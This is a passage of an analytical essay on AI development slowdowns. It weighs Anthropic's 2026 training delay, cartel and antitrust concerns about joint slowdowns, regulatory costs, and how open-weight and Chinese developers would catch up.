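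Anthropic's November delay is a better test because no incident forced it. Tech Trenches doubts that it proves much, since only Anthropic knew the original date and only it will decide when its safety work is good enough. The company had already told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but points out that the products that earned money that quarter arrived on schedule.

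The delay may even have suited shareholders by saving money. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and only 27% of that went to serving paying customers, according to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026). The rest, about $6.5 billion, went to training, research, free users and other purposes, which averages $1.5 billion every six weeks. The delay would save much less than $1.5 billion, because pretraining is only part of that spending and Anthropic may have to pay for its chips whether it uses them or not.

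Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The essay may have had little to do with the rise, because MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them. AI stocks had fallen in September after executives called for the whole industry to slow down, so investors may fear a general slowdown much more than a short delay at one company.

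The main reason to doubt that the pauses slowed AI much is that they were short. Six weeks is only 6% to 12% of the extra year or two that Amodei wants. If Anthropic stopped improving its models completely for six weeks and worked for the other 46 at the pace METR estimates, 1.9 times its earlier one, it would still make about 1.7 times as much progress in a year as it did before the acceleration. A company can evidently stop alone for weeks, but no leading developer has shown that it would stop for a year while its rivals continued.

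### Is a joint slowdown a cartel?

A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to limit what they sell, or how hard they compete, to increase their profits. AI companies could have the same motive for slowing down together. In the patent race described earlier, which involves no danger, a common owner of both laboratories takes longer to make the discovery than two rivals do, but earns more than they do combined. Companies could therefore want a joint slowdown even if AI were perfectly safe, and their customers would wait longer for better products.

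Critics also suspect the leading companies of seeking rules that would keep newcomers out. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules designed for developers with many lawyers let those developers write the rules and shut out competitors, according to Freedom Bunker. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to gain influence over regulation. In October 2026, a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked, and one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas the debate over AI is public.

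AI companies' public support for regulation can also differ from their private lobbying. Axios reported that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

US antitrust law could make a private agreement risky even if the companies' motives were good. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that it could ban competitive bidding among engineers because low bids might lead to dangerous work. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Sharing safety tests would probably be easier to defend in court than agreeing on how fast to train models. Amodei wrote that some useful forms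 of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

A public rule that bound every developer would avoid most of this problem, because companies would be obeying a law instead of making a deal with each other. American companies are generally allowed to lobby together for such a law. A regulator could also consider the interests of customers and bystanders, which a cartel would ignore.

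The rule could still favor large companies. If compliance cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on it, while one with $100 million would spend half. Lawmakers could exempt small developers, as Anthropic suggests where possible, but an exempt company might later build something dangerous. Amodei's waiting period, by contrast, would apply only to models significantly more capable than earlier ones. It would slow the leaders most and give followers time to catch up, whereas an incumbent would want a cartel to hold followers back.

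### Developers outside an agreement

A slowdown among the leading companies would also give other developers time to catch up. Open-weight developers are the hardest case, because once they publish a model, nobody can recall it and users can remove its safeguards.

Open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed models in early 2026. Suppose the closed developers stop for a year, while open-weight developers continue at half their usual speed because they have no new leading models to learn from. The open-weight developers catch up after eight months and finish the year ahead by two months of normal progress. The frontier is still ten months behind where it would have been, but anyone can now download the most capable model. If the closed developers had also slowed to half speed instead of stopping, the open-weight developers would have stayed four months behind.

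How soon outsiders would catch up therefore depends largely on how well they can advance without leaders to copy. If they kept their full speed, they would catch up in four months if the leaders stopped completely, or in eight months if the leaders went at half speed.

A US law could bind American open-weight developers, but not directly DeepSeek or other Chinese developers. The American developers include Amazon, which did not sign the six-company accord and recently introduced an open-weight model called Ergo. Amodei would slow the Chinese developers by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, protecting models better against theft, and preventing unauthorized distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model. These measures would make a slowdown safer for the companies taking part. But the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper,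 has already called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI, and tighter restrictions could make China less willing to join an agreement.
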